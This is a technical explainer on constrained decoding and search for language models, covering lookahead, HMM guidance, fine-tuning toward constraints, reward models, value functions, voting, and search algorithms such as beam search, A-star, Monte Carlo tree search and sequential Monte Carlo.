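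The lookahead mainly improved how the sentences read. With GPT-2 after training, the share of words included hardly changed, but human judges' overall rating rose from 2.50 to about 2.60 on a three-point scale. Without the training, the rating rose from 2.50 to 2.70. Given "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run", grid beam search produced "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape", while the lookahead version produced "A dog running with a ball in its mouth".

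On a harder task, GPT-2 had to generate a question containing the keywords, without having been trained to do so. The lookahead raised the share of keywords included from 90.6% to 100%.

### Solving a simpler model exactly

GeLaTo (Zhang et al., 2023) and its successor Ctrl-G look ahead over the whole remaining text instead of a few tokens. They do this with a hidden Markov model (HMM), the stand-in for the language model mentioned earlier. An HMM is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states, which alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. The program can therefore merge prefixes that lead to the same state, as it could with a Markov chain.

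The procedure has two stages of preparation and two that repeat for every token.

1. Generate a large number of texts with the language model, and train an HMM to predict them.
2. Work backwards from the end of the text. For each hidden state and each number of remaining tokens, compute the probability that the required word will still appear.
3. For each possible next token, use the HMM to work out how likely each hidden state would be after it, and average the table's entries with those weights. This gives the HMM's reach probability.
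4. Multiply it by the language model's probability for the token, rescale, and draw the next token.

For example, an HMM might have two states, "coastal" and "inland". The coastal state produces "lighthouse" 5% of the time and the inland state 0.1% of the time. After each token, the HMM has a 90% chance of staying in the same state. With one token left, the chance of getting the word is 5% from the coastal state and 0.1% from the inland state. With two left, the chance from the coastal state is the 5% chance of getting the word now, plus the 95% chance of not getting it now times the average chance of getting it on the last token. That average is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 0.1%. The same calculation fills in the rest of the table.

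| Tokens left | Coastal state | Inland state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 13.0% | 1.6% |

Suppose the language model gives "harbour" a probability of 20% and "office" 80%, with three more tokens to follow. Under the HMM, the probability of being in the coastal state is 80% after "harbour" and 10% after "office". The probability of reaching the required word is then 10.7% after "harbour" and 2.8% after "office", and the corrected probability of "harbour" is 49%.

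The table stays manageable. With 4,000 hidden states, 32 tokens and one required word, it has at most 256,000 entries, including a factor of two for tracking whether the word has already appeared. Ctrl-G generalises this tracking to any rule that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton is a simple machine with a limited number of states, which here record how much of the rule the text has met. The rule can involve several words, their order or positions, or the length of the text, and the same HMM works for all of them. Ten words in any order would need 1,024 states to record which ones have appeared. This is the same exponential growth as in the most thorough version of beam search, but here it enlarges the table without adding calls to the language model.

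The reach probability is exact for the HMM and approximate for the language model. The approximation doesn't put the required word at risk, because the HMM gives a reach probability of zero to any token that would make the word impossible, and the program never chooses such a token. A poor HMM does make the text leading up to the word worse. If it gave every allowed token the same reach probability, the method would reduce to masking. In the lighthouse example, the HMM would help only if its hidden state preserved the difference between "coast" and "road" while the model wrote "to the".

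### Training the model instead

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, train the model to meet the requirement, so an ordinary next-token loop should then produce the word without any search.

The experiments used nine single words and GPT-2. In every 100,000 texts that the model writes, "US" appears in 700, "amazing" in about 100, "restaurant" in about 60 and "amusing" in 6. Someone who kept generating new texts would need an average of about 1,700 to get "restaurant" and 17,000 to get "amusing".

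The training aims at the conditioned distribution. The program draws texts and ignores those that lack the word. For each of the others, it adjusts the model's parameters to make the text more probable, using the same kind of weight as importance sampling. At first, very few texts contain the word. When the trained model gets closer to the conditioned distribution than the model the program is drawing from, the program switches to drawing from the trained model. More of the texts then contain the word, which matters most when the word is rare.

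They ran the same training for lists of words and for qualities such as "very positive", 17 experiments in all. After 30,000 steps, the average share of texts that met the requirement was still rising but hadn't reached 100%. The remaining failures may occur because the training also keeps the model close to the original. In a separate test, they generated a million texts, kept the roughly 4,600 that contained "amazing", and trained GPT-2 on most of those in the ordinary way. The version that best predicted the held-out examples used the word only 56% of the time. Further training raised that share, but by then the model was memorising its examples.

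A success rate of 56% is still useful if the program can check the output and try again. It would need fewer than two tries on average, compared with about a thousand at the listed frequency for "amazing". However, it has to repeat the training for every new word.

Khalifa and colleagues also trained a model to maximise the function that defines their target distribution, instead of sampling in proportion to it. When the requirement was "very positive" text, the model met it by writing the same sentence in all 10,000 sampled texts: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!"

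### Letting a model write the search

All these methods need someone to design the search or the training. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives that job to a language model. In its system, DisCIPL, a large model (GPT-4o) reads the task and writes a short program, which then directs many copies of a much smaller model (Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters) as they write all of the final text. If the program crashes, the large model gets the error message and tries again.

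The tasks came from COLLIE, a benchmark for writing text under strict formal requirements. One kind of task requires a sentence with given words at given positions. The program for such a task lets the small model write freely until the text reaches a fixed position, then forces the required word and multiplies the candidate's score by the probability that the small model gave that word. In one example, the fourth word has to be "Glasgow". A candidate that starts "The year begins" gets a very low score when the program adds "Glasgow", and the program replaces that candidate with a copy of a better one.

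This is the forcing and weighting procedure from the lighthouse example, but it discards weak candidates along the way. Each search below kept 32 candidates. GPT-4o-mini, a different language model, rated the coherence of every text, including those that broke the rules.

| System | Sentences that met the requirements | Coherence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 alone | 4% | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 9.1 |
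| DisCIPL, write whole sentences and check them | 11% | 8.6 |
| DisCIPL, weigh candidates at the end | 87% | 5.3 |
| DisCIPL, discard weak candidates along the way | 81% | 5.7 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 95% | 7.7 |

The search raised the small model's share of valid sentences from 4% to over 80%, well above that of the larger model that wrote the program. Ordinary beam search left it at 4%, since the most probable sentences are no more likely than others to have the right word in fourth place. But the valid sentences often read badly, and o1 did better on both validity and readability without an outer search.

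An automatically written search can also mistakenly discard a candidate that has just used a required word. On a task that only required certain words to appear, results got worse when the number of candidates went above eight. The program scored candidates after every word with a prompt that didn't mention the required words, so a candidate that had just used one looked improbable, and a larger group offered more chances to replace it. Grid beam search was designed to solve this problem. Grand and colleagues suggest letting each candidate write several words, up to the next required one, before comparing them. The large model that wrote the programs tended to compare candidates after every word, even when it had seen an expert's example.

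### Asking for the word

Much of this work was done when language models couldn't reliably follow an instruction to use a word. In tests by Grand and colleagues, GPT-4o was nearly perfect at including given words when the prompt asked for them. But it had trouble placing a word anywhere except the start of a sentence, and it couldn't reliably count characters. The reasoning model o1 was close to perfect overall, but still failed some tasks that involved counting characters or placing words in a paragraph.

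Both models date from 2024, and o1 was run only once on each task, so these failures are weak evidence about what current models can't do, but the pattern is still informative. A model has many chances to include a word somewhere in a text, but only one to put it in fourth place or to end on exactly the right character. Reasoning helps here because the model can write a draft, count and try again before it answers.

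Prompting is usually enough to get a single word into a short text. A search or a mask is still useful when a failure would have serious consequences, since Papay and Klinger note that relying on a prompt means accepting some chance of failure. It is also useful with a small model, or when someone wants to know what the model would have written if the word had come up by itself. A prompt that asks for "lighthouse" changes the prefix, so it may change the kind of sentence the model writes.

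In preliminary tests, Papay and Klinger found that naming the required words in the prompt changed those words' average probabilities so much that the fair version of grid beam search became erratic.

### When another speaker takes turns

In every case so far, the program controls all the text between the prompt and the word, but in a conversation the other speaker writes some of it. *Target-Guided Open-Domain Conversation* (Tang et al., 2019) describes a system that chats with someone and tries to steer the conversation to a given word, which either speaker may say. At each turn, the system picks a keyword for its next message that is closer in meaning to the target than the current keyword, then picks a reply that fits the new keyword. Later systems, such as one by Qin et al. (2020), also use a graph of which keywords are related.

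Like Directed Beam Search, this approach relies on similarity of meaning and doesn't work out what the other person is likely to say. A full plan would need to. If m is the system's next message and u is the user's reply, the best achievable reach probability is

```
R(s) = max over m of  sum over u of  P(u | s, m) × R(s + m + u)
```

The system can choose its own message but not the reply, so it picks the message with the highest chance of reaching the required word, averaged over the possible replies. Suppose the word is "lighthouse" and the system can ask about sailing or about holidays. One person in five sails, and for them the chance of reaching the word is 90%, but for everyone else it is 10%. The question about holidays gets a useful reply 70% of the time, after which the chance is 50%, and otherwise it is 20%. The average is 26% for sailing and 41% for holidays, so the system asks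 about holidays. A program that treated the replies as its own text would ask about sailing, because the single best path, at 90%, starts there.

The system also can't take back a message when the reply leads away from the required word, and it needs a way to estimate how likely each reply is. Tang and colleagues tested their system partly by having it talk to another program that played the user, but a plan that works on a simulated user may fail on a person who changes the subject.

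If the required word is "lighthouse", the system could simply use it in its first message, so the task also requires each message to follow naturally from the one before. A language model's probabilities can help judge whether it does, but the user may still notice that the conversation keeps moving towards topics related to the sea.

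## The scores a search can use

A program can check with certainty whether a text contains the word "lighthouse", but it usually can't check whether a proof idea is promising or an answer is right. In those cases, it has to rank its candidates by some other score.

Some scores only work on finished texts, which is enough for a program that writes ten complete answers and returns the best one. A program that drops candidates halfway needs a score for unfinished texts, which can save it a great deal of work. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the monkey that types at random until it produces Shakespeare. Suppose the monkey has 26 keys and the target is "lighthouse". If a perfect checker looks at every letter and deletes the wrong ones, the monkey needs about 26 tries per letter, or 260 keystrokes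 in total. If the checker looks only at complete ten-letter strings, the monkey needs to type about 140 trillion strings.

Checking is easy here because every correct beginning of "lighthouse" can still become "lighthouse". In an unfinished proof, however, every line may be valid without leading toward the conclusion. A score for unfinished text therefore has to predict how the text will end, ideally by estimating the reach probability. If the score assesses only the text so far, the search can drop the wrong candidates.

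### The model's own probability

The score that takes the least computation is the probability the model gives to the text, since the program already calculates it for every prefix during generation. But it is a poor predictor of how the finished text will turn out. Eikema and Aziz (2020) point out in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that beam search can therefore drop a good translation too early.

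*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search that always finds a machine translation model's most probable translation. It starts with the best translation from beam search and explores the alternatives one branch at a time, abandoning a branch as soon as its probability falls below that of the best finished translation so far. This never discards the most probable translation, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a branch can only become less probable as it grows. Stahlberg and Byrne ran the search on 2,169 English sentences, translating them into German.

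| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 texts | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty text, containing only the end token. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, it was almost always empty. Beam search got good results because it usually failed to find the most probable translation.

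An empty text's probability depends on only one token, the end token. If the model gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.5, the whole translation has a probability of about one in a million. The empty text is then more probable even if the end token has a probability of only one in 100,000. Ruling out very short translations didn't help much, because the most probable of the remaining translations were still far too short. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens fixed the length. With that change, exact search scored 36.4 on about half of the test set, slightly below the 37.0 of plain beam search.

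Repetition is a common failure in open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 texts soon wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over. With 64 or more, it ended the text immediately. They also found that the vast majority of phrases they tested, even random ones, became more probable with each repetition. A person who had just read the same sentence three times might also expect a fourth. As a result, another repetition hardly lowers the text's total probability, whereas a new sentence does. Human writing regularly includes words to which the model assigns low probability, so a text that is much more probable than human writing is usually a bad sign.

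### The model or the objective

Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the translation model was at fault. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) lists many others who blamed a bias towards short sentences, the architecture or the training. Eikema and Aziz replied that the mistake is to look for the single most probable text. When they sampled translations from the model instead, the lengths and word choices were mostly close to those of human translations, while beam search's output strayed from them. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence, and the distinct translations among these covered on average between 16% and 58% of the model's probability, depending on the language pair. When the probability is spread so thinly, the most probable text can be almost arbitrary, and it may be the empty text even though the model rarely produces it.

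Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfect model would have this problem. Suppose a scientific paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but a small share of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract is so improbable that the bad texts rank highest once their combined share exceeds 8 × 10⁻³⁰. A perfect model would reproduce that ranking, even though sampling from it would almost never produce a bad text. If there were only 20 good answers, as there might be when translating a simple sentence, the bad texts would have to make up more than a third of the data to rank highest.

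Their measurements fit this explanation. For LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model not trained to follow instructions, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. For two versions trained on complete responses, the most probable response was empty for 16% and 7.7% of prompts. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the length in advance, nearly all of the most probable translations and story endings were fluent as long as the length left room for a full sentence. They could test lengths only up to 12 tokens.

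So exact search can produce good texts if it has a better objective. Maximising probability can even beat sampling. In another of their examples, each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. The most probable story has no errors, while sampled stories average ten and only about one in 38,000 has none.

### Whether probable answers are right

Text probability has recently attracted renewed interest as a score for reasoning. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes power sampling, which raises the probability of every complete text to a power α above 1 and rescales. Lowering the temperature does something similar, but one token at a time. In the earlier example, the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. If A has two possible second tokens at 0.5 each, and B has two at 0.9 and 0.1, sampling at a temperature of 0.25 picks A 84% of the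 time. Power sampling with α = 4 picks A only 49% of the time, because the most probable complete text starts with B.

The 2025 paper reports that this made a model without extra training about as good at reasoning as one trained by reinforcement learning. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) tested the assumption behind it on three families of models, six benchmarks and eight ways of generating text. More probable answers were usually more likely to be correct when compared across the questions in a benchmark, but among several answers to the same question, the relation was often weak and had no consistent direction. Settings that produced more probable text didn't reliably produce more correct answers.

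The pattern across questions presumably arises because a model is confident on easy questions and gets them right. But a search has to choose between answers to one question. Zenn and Geiping also derive that, for a small increase in α, the change in accuracy on a question equals the covariance between correctness and log-probability among its answers. Power sampling therefore helps only where the correct answers are already more probable. This was more common on questions the model mostly answered correctly anyway.

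*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), which shares its main title with the original paper, still holds that the more probable continuations of a single prompt tend to be correct. It infers this from what reinforcement learning does to models, whereas Zenn and Geiping measured it directly. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) argues that the existing programs don't sample from the power distribution, and that a faithful method brings only modest gains and sometimes distorts the length of the text. When *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied power sampling to a small Qwen model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

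### Rules, tests and proof checkers

When a rule defines the target, an ordinary program can check it with negligible compute compared with a model call. Some rules can be checked on unfinished text and others can't, as with the banned and required words discussed earlier. The typical error is a rule that doesn't capture what its designer wanted, such as a check for "lighthouse" that passes "She followed the lighthouse", which contains the word but makes little sense.

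Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A run can take milliseconds or many minutes, depending on the software. An unfinished function usually won't run, so the tests score finished code. Code that passes can still fail on an untested input. The share of tests passed gives a search more information than a plain pass or fail, though code that passes nine tests out of ten may need a complete rewrite to pass the last one.

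Proof checkers for formal languages such as Lean check every step of a proof against the rules of logic, usually without calling a language model. They almost never accept an invalid proof, so the main risk is that the formal statement differs from the theorem the user had in mind. They can also confirm that each step of an unfinished proof is legal and list the goals that remain, but this doesn't show that the proof can be finished from there.

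### Outcome and process reward models

Many problems have no such checker. A common substitute is an outcome reward model, which is usually a language model retrained to output one number for a complete solution. It is trained on solutions to problems with known answers, each labeled "correct" if its final answer matches. The label doesn't depend on the working, so a lucky guess gets the same label as a sound solution. Scoring a solution takes about as much compute as reading it once, because the reward model generates no text.

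A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In the standard version, people label the steps of sample solutions, and the model is trained on each solution only up to its first mistake. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) interpret the score as the probability that a step is correct if all the earlier steps are. The product over all steps is then the probability that the whole solution is correct. Eight steps at 0.95 give a probability of 0.66, and twelve give 0.54. Longer solutions tend to score lower, as they do with text probability, but here the lower score is justified because each extra step is another chance to go wrong.

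A process reward model can score an unfinished solution in a single pass, but the score reflects only the steps already taken. Fadeeva and colleagues describe solutions that restate the problem or list its constraints without introducing a useful strategy. Each step is correct and may score highly, but the solution gets no closer to an answer.

Recent evidence suggests that learned step scores can be miscalibrated. For example, steps with a score of 0.8 may be correct more or less than 80% of the time. The scores may also transfer poorly to subjects outside the training data. Miscalibration does less harm when a program only ranks candidates by score than when it multiplies or adds the scores.

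### Forecasts of the outcome

FUDGE, a method that Kevin Yang and Dan Klein published in 2021, forecasts an attribute of the finished text, such as its topic or formality. It trains a small classifier on labeled texts, giving every prefix the label of the whole text, so the classifier learns how often texts with a given beginning end up with the attribute. During generation, FUDGE applies the conditioning rule with the classifier's forecast in place of R. Its uses included completing rhyming couplets.

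Running a small classifier once takes little compute, but the program needs a forecast for every token it considers, so it evaluates only the more probable ones. The forecast is least certain near the beginning, when the text could still continue in many different ways. If the training texts come from another source, the classifier learns how those texts end, which may differ from how the model would end them.

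A value function can avoid this mismatch by learning from the model's own continuations. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, took the idea from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining search with a network that estimates who will win. They let a language model attempt training problems, scored the results, and trained a second network to predict the result from every intermediate step. The training minimises

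```
(v(s) − z)²
```

where v(s) is the network's forecast for prefix s and z is the final result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure in the simplest case. (Another version blends the result with the network's forecasts for later steps.) A single attempt is a noisy label, since a good start can still end badly. But the squared error is smallest when the forecast equals the average result, and the average of these ones and zeros is the reach probability.

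Fadeeva and colleagues reduce the noise by sampling ten continuations from each prefix and using the share that reach the correct answer as the label. With only ten samples, the label is still noisy. If the true chance of success is 50%, the label is typically off by about 16 percentage points. If the true chance is 3%, all ten continuations fail about three-quarters of the time, which makes the label zero. The network can average out some of this noise across similar prefixes.

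Producing the labels takes a lot of compute because of all these continuations, but the finished network needs only one pass over the text per call. Some developers use the same sampling to label the steps for a process reward model, so readers can't tell from that name alone whether a score rates the latest step or predicts the final outcome.

A value function also depends on the model that wrote the continuations, because a stronger model might succeed from a prefix where a weaker one usually fails. Feng and colleagues use the results of the search to improve the language model, then retrain the value function.

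### Asking a model to judge

A program can also prompt a language model without special training to rate a candidate. The model can rate finished or unfinished text, including on qualities that are hard to define with rules. Each call usually takes a lot of computation, because the model often generates an explanation before the score. Feng and colleagues found that such ratings weren't always reliable, which was one of their reasons for training a value function.

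*Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (Mendes and Ritter, 2025) compared several judges on a simulated shopping website, keeping everything else the same. GPT-3.5 proposed the actions, and the program always took the one the judge rated highest.

| Judge | Success rate on 500 tasks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 26.4% |
| A reasoning model of the same size | 24.6% |
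| GPT-3.5 | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 after training as a judge | 36.6% |

These models are old, so the differences in success rate are more informative than the success rates themselves. A better judge raised the success rate by up to 14 points with the same model proposing the actions. The small reasoning model was no better than the ordinary one.

Mendes and Ritter trained the judge in the last row without any information about which purchases were right. The original judge rated the pages that each possible action would lead to, and the highest rating became the label for the current page. The new judge learned to write out this one-step lookahead before giving its rating. They report that searching with it cost 37 times less than an earlier tree search. But the training never compares ratings with real outcomes, so if the original judge overrates a page, the new one can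 learn to overrate the pages that lead to it.

### Agreement among answers

Another option, called majority voting or self-consistency, is to sample several solutions and return the most common final answer. Counting the votes takes almost no compute, but the program first has to generate many complete solutions, and it must be able to tell which final answers match. Voting alone can't score an unfinished text.

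Voting avoids the problem with choosing the most probable text. A correct answer may have thousands of possible derivations, each very improbable, and voting counts them together. For translation, where samples rarely match exactly, Eikema and Aziz recommend a similar method that picks the translation most similar, on average, to the other samples.

Feng and colleagues also describe two ways to combine the samples with an outcome reward model, which are to add up the scores for each answer or to take the answer with the single highest score. The choice can change the result, as in this example with six solutions:

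| Answer | Scores | Votes | Total score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.6, 0.6 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 18 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Majority voting picks 12, adding up the scores for each answer picks 15, and taking the solution with the highest score picks 18. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that adding up the scores is a form of importance sampling. If each score is the true probability that a solution is correct, the totals estimate how often each answer would appear among correct solutions.

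A majority vote typically fails when the model makes one particular mistake more often than it reaches the right answer. If it reaches the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) cites evidence that repeated samples can settle on a stable but wrong consensus.

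### How often to check

A program that can score unfinished text also has to decide how often to do so. In mathematics, the program usually calls the verifier, the model that judges the candidates, after every step, where a step is the text up to the next blank line. Chen and colleagues let the program write several steps between checks. It keeps the best few partial solutions, extends each one without checking, then writes several versions of the next step and scores them.

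Suppose a solution has 12 steps, and the program keeps four partial solutions and tries four versions of the next step for each. By the paper's compute formula, checking every step requires 192 generated steps and 192 verifier calls, while checking every third step requires 96 generated steps and 64 calls.

Many of the extra checks provided little information. In over half of cases, a process reward model's score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps. With a strong mathematics model and a small verifier, checking every third step gave the highest accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It was also slightly more accurate than checking every step while using about a quarter of the computation. A weaker, general-purpose model did best with a check at every step. On the harder AIME problems, less frequent checks tended to work better for all the models at medium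 and large compute budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that broader exploration may help more on these problems, or that the verifier may be less reliable on them. With a large enough budget, checking every second step with a larger verifier also beat checking every step with a small one.

The monkey benefits from a check after every letter because its guesses are random and its checker is perfect. Frequent checks help a good language model less, because it often gets several steps right in a row and a fallible verifier may reject some of those steps.

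In *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) claim instead that a larger budget favours more frequent checks. Their results contradict this on easy problems, where scoring only finished solutions gave 89.7% accuracy at the larger budget and scoring every step gave 87.4%. They also used a different reward model for each method, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of checking more often.

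## The procedures that select among candidates

Two search loops that use the same model and score can return different texts because they differ in which candidates they keep and when they drop the rest. Some procedures maximise the score, and others sample from a target distribution.

### Choosing among finished texts

Best-of-N maximises a score over a random sample:

1. Draw N complete continuations independently with the next-token loop.
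2. Score each one.
3. Return the one with the highest score.

As N grows, the result of best-of-N approaches the highest-scoring text that the model can write, but slowly. The chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of the model's texts, as ranked by the score, is 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 10% for N = 10 and 63% for N = 100. Best-of-N can make a text at most N times as probable as it was under the model, since one of the N draws has to produce it.

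A yes-or-no score creates ties. If the program breaks them at random and at least one draw succeeds, the result is an exact draw from the distribution conditioned on success.

Rejection sampling gives the same guarantee for graded scores. It needs a ceiling M that no score exceeds.

1. Draw one complete continuation and score it.
2. Return it with probability score/M.
3. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.

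Rejection sampling keeps each draw with probability equal to its score divided by a ceiling M, which samples from the model's distribution multiplied by the score. The average number of draws needed is M divided by the average score. Suppose the program draws only the first word of the lighthouse sentence and uses the known reach probability as the score. With M = 1, it needs 19 draws on average. With M = 0.20, it always keeps "coast", keeps "ridge" one time in four and "road" one time in twenty, and needs only 3.8 draws on average. Both ceilings give the right proportions. With M = 0.05, it would always keep both "coast" and "ridge", so "coast" would come out too rarely. For a learned score, the right ceiling may be unknown.

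### Beam search

Beam search drops candidates at every step, before they are finished:

1. Start with the prompt as the only text in the beam.
2. Extend each text in the beam with several possible tokens or steps.
3. Score all the extended texts.
4. Keep the K best and drop the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the texts are finished, then return the best one.

Beam search looks for the highest-scoring text but can miss it, because it never returns to a text it has dropped. When the lighthouse texts are ranked by the model's probability, a beam of width one keeps only "road", as before. A beam of width two also keeps "coast", and so finds the more probable sentence (0.040 against 0.007).

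If the program instead ranked the first words by probability times reach probability, a beam width of one would be enough, so a wide beam partly makes up for a poor forecast of reach probability.

### Best-first search and A-star

Beam search only compares texts that have taken the same number of steps. Best-first search compares all unfinished texts, whatever their length:

1. Put the prompt on a list of open texts.
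2. Take the text with the lowest cost off the list. If it is finished, return it.
3. Otherwise, generate several continuations of it, compute their costs and add them to the list.
4. Go back to step 2.

Early alternatives stay on the list, so the program can return to one at any time. This procedure also selects the best candidate, but the best is the one with the lowest cost rather than the highest score.

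In A-star, the total cost is f = g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is the estimated remaining cost. To find the most probable sentence that ends on "lighthouse", the program can use the negative logarithm of the probability as the cost, so that adding costs is the same as multiplying probabilities.

| First word | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| road | 0.36 | 4.61 | 4.96 |
| coast | 1.61 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
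| ridge | 2.30 | 3.00 | 5.30 |

A program that used g alone would extend "road" first. With h added, it extends "coast" first and never needs to return to the other two. In a tree like this one, A-star always finds the lowest-cost text if h never overestimates the remaining cost. For open-ended text, designers rarely have a useful h with that property.

*A\*-Decoding* (Chatziveroglou, 2025) uses a process reward model instead. It sets h to 1 − r, where r is the reward for the unfinished text, between 0 and 1. When h falls, g rises by the same amount and f stays the same, but when h rises, g doesn't change, so f rises. As a result, f reflects only how much the reward has dropped along the way. A text whose reward went from 0.6 to 0.9 and then to 0.7 ranks behind one that stayed at 0.6, although its current reward is higher. This is a reasonable rule for avoiding bad steps, but it doesn't measure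 the distance to a solution, and the classical guarantee doesn't apply.

The program also limits how many texts it keeps at each depth. It keeps them in order of arrival, and once it reaches the limit, it discards any later text, however good its score.

Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, use no separate score at all. Tree of Thoughts is a 2023 framework in which a model proposes several next steps, called thoughts, and usually rates them too. Their version adapts Levin tree search, a best-first search with this cost:

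```
cost = number of steps so far / probability of the text so far
```

The number of texts the program extends before it finishes is limited. Let c be the lowest ratio of steps to probability among the finished texts. Until the program reaches the text with that ratio, it extends only texts whose ratio is at most c, so each of these has taken at most c times its probability in steps. No explored branch continues another, so the probabilities at the ends of the branches add up to at most one, and the branches have at most c steps in total. Every extended text lies on one of these branches, so the program extends at most c texts. If only sentences ending on "lighthouse" counted as finished, the one with "coast" would take four steps and have a probability of 0.04, so the program would extend at most 4/0.04 = 100 texts.

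In practice, the program samples only three thoughts for each extension, so the limit covers only solutions in the sampled tree. The program also returns the first finished text it reaches, correct or not. It relies entirely on the model's probability, and Zenn and Geiping found that this is often a weak guide to which of several answers to one question is right.

Pendurkar and Sharon mainly compare Levin tree search with guided depth-first search, which extends the best child of the current text and goes back only when a branch fails. Suppose there are two possible first thoughts, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. The likelier thought leads to an even split at every later step, and the other leads straight to the solution in two more steps. Depth-first search takes the likelier thought and explores everything below it. Levin tree search extends whichever text has the lowest ratio of depth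 to probability. It extends the likelier thought once, which produces two continuations with ratios of 2/0.255 = 7.8 each. It then switches to the other branch, where the ratio is only 3/0.49 = 6.1 at the solution.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The procedures described so far rate each unfinished text once. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero uses, keeps updating each text's rating as results come in from its continuations.

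1. Select: start at the prompt and repeatedly take the next step with the highest selection score, until reaching a text with no continuations in the tree.
2. Expand: use the model to generate several next steps.
3. Evaluate: estimate how the text will turn out with a value function. The classical version instead completes the text and scores the result.
4. Back up: for every step on the path, add one to its visit count and include the new result in its average value.
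5. After a fixed number of rounds, commit to a step, usually the one with the most visits.

The selection score that Feng and colleagues use for a step a from text s is

```
Q(s, a) + c × P(a | s) × √(total visits to all steps from s) / (1 + N(s, a))
```

Q is the average value of the results so far. The second term encourages exploration by favoring steps to which the model assigns high probability (P) and that have few visits (N). The constant c sets how much exploration counts.

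In the lighthouse example, suppose the value function returns the exact reach probability and c is 1. Applying the formula gives approximately these visit counts for the first word:

| Rounds | road | coast | ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 | 31 | 65 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 870 | 19 |

The first visits mostly go to "road" because the model assigns it a high probability. The values then shift the search to "coast". Choosing the most visited word would give "road" after 10 rounds and "coast" after 100.

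This procedure maximises. Feng and colleagues sometimes draw the next step at random according to the visit counts, which adds variety but doesn't sample from the conditioned distribution. In the table, the share of "coast" rises from 40% to 87%, while its conditioned share is 76.9% however long the search runs.

Some versions back up the highest value instead of the average. If two out of ten continuations of "coast" reach the lighthouse, the average is 0.2 and the maximum is 1. Wei and colleagues recommend the maximum for code with reliable tests, since one working program is enough, and the average for mathematics, where the scores are noisier. A single mistakenly high score can misdirect a search that uses the maximum.

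Programs also differ in when they commit to a step. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, one version commits after each step and can't go back. Another starts every round from the original prompt, so it can still change the first step late in the search, but it often uses more tokens.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo also extends a group of texts in parallel, but it samples from a target distribution:

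1. Start with K copies of the prompt, called particles.
2. Extend each one with a random draw from a proposal distribution, often the model's own.
3. Give each extended text a weight.
4. Draw K texts from the group with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Some texts get copied and others disappear.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the texts are finished, then draw one in proportion to the final weights.

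With 1,000 particles, the first draw gives about 700 texts with "road", 200 with "coast" and 100 with "ridge". Weighting each text by its reach probability, as with the ten forced sentences, gives totals of 7, 40 and 5. Resampling then leaves about 135, 769 and 96 texts, matching the conditioned proportions. A beam search using the same numbers would lose these proportions because it would fill its places with copies of the best word or with the best few different words.

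The reach probability is unknown in a real task, so Zhao and colleagues train a "twist function", ψ, to estimate the expected final score from an unfinished text. If q is the proposal distribution, the weight of a new token w is

```
weight = [p(w | s) / q(w | s)] × ψ(s + w) / ψ(s)
```

At the last token, the true score replaces ψ(s + w). When the program multiplies a text's weights over all the steps, each ψ after the prompt appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. A bad twist function therefore makes the sampling noisier, but the method's estimate of the overall reach probability is still correct on average.

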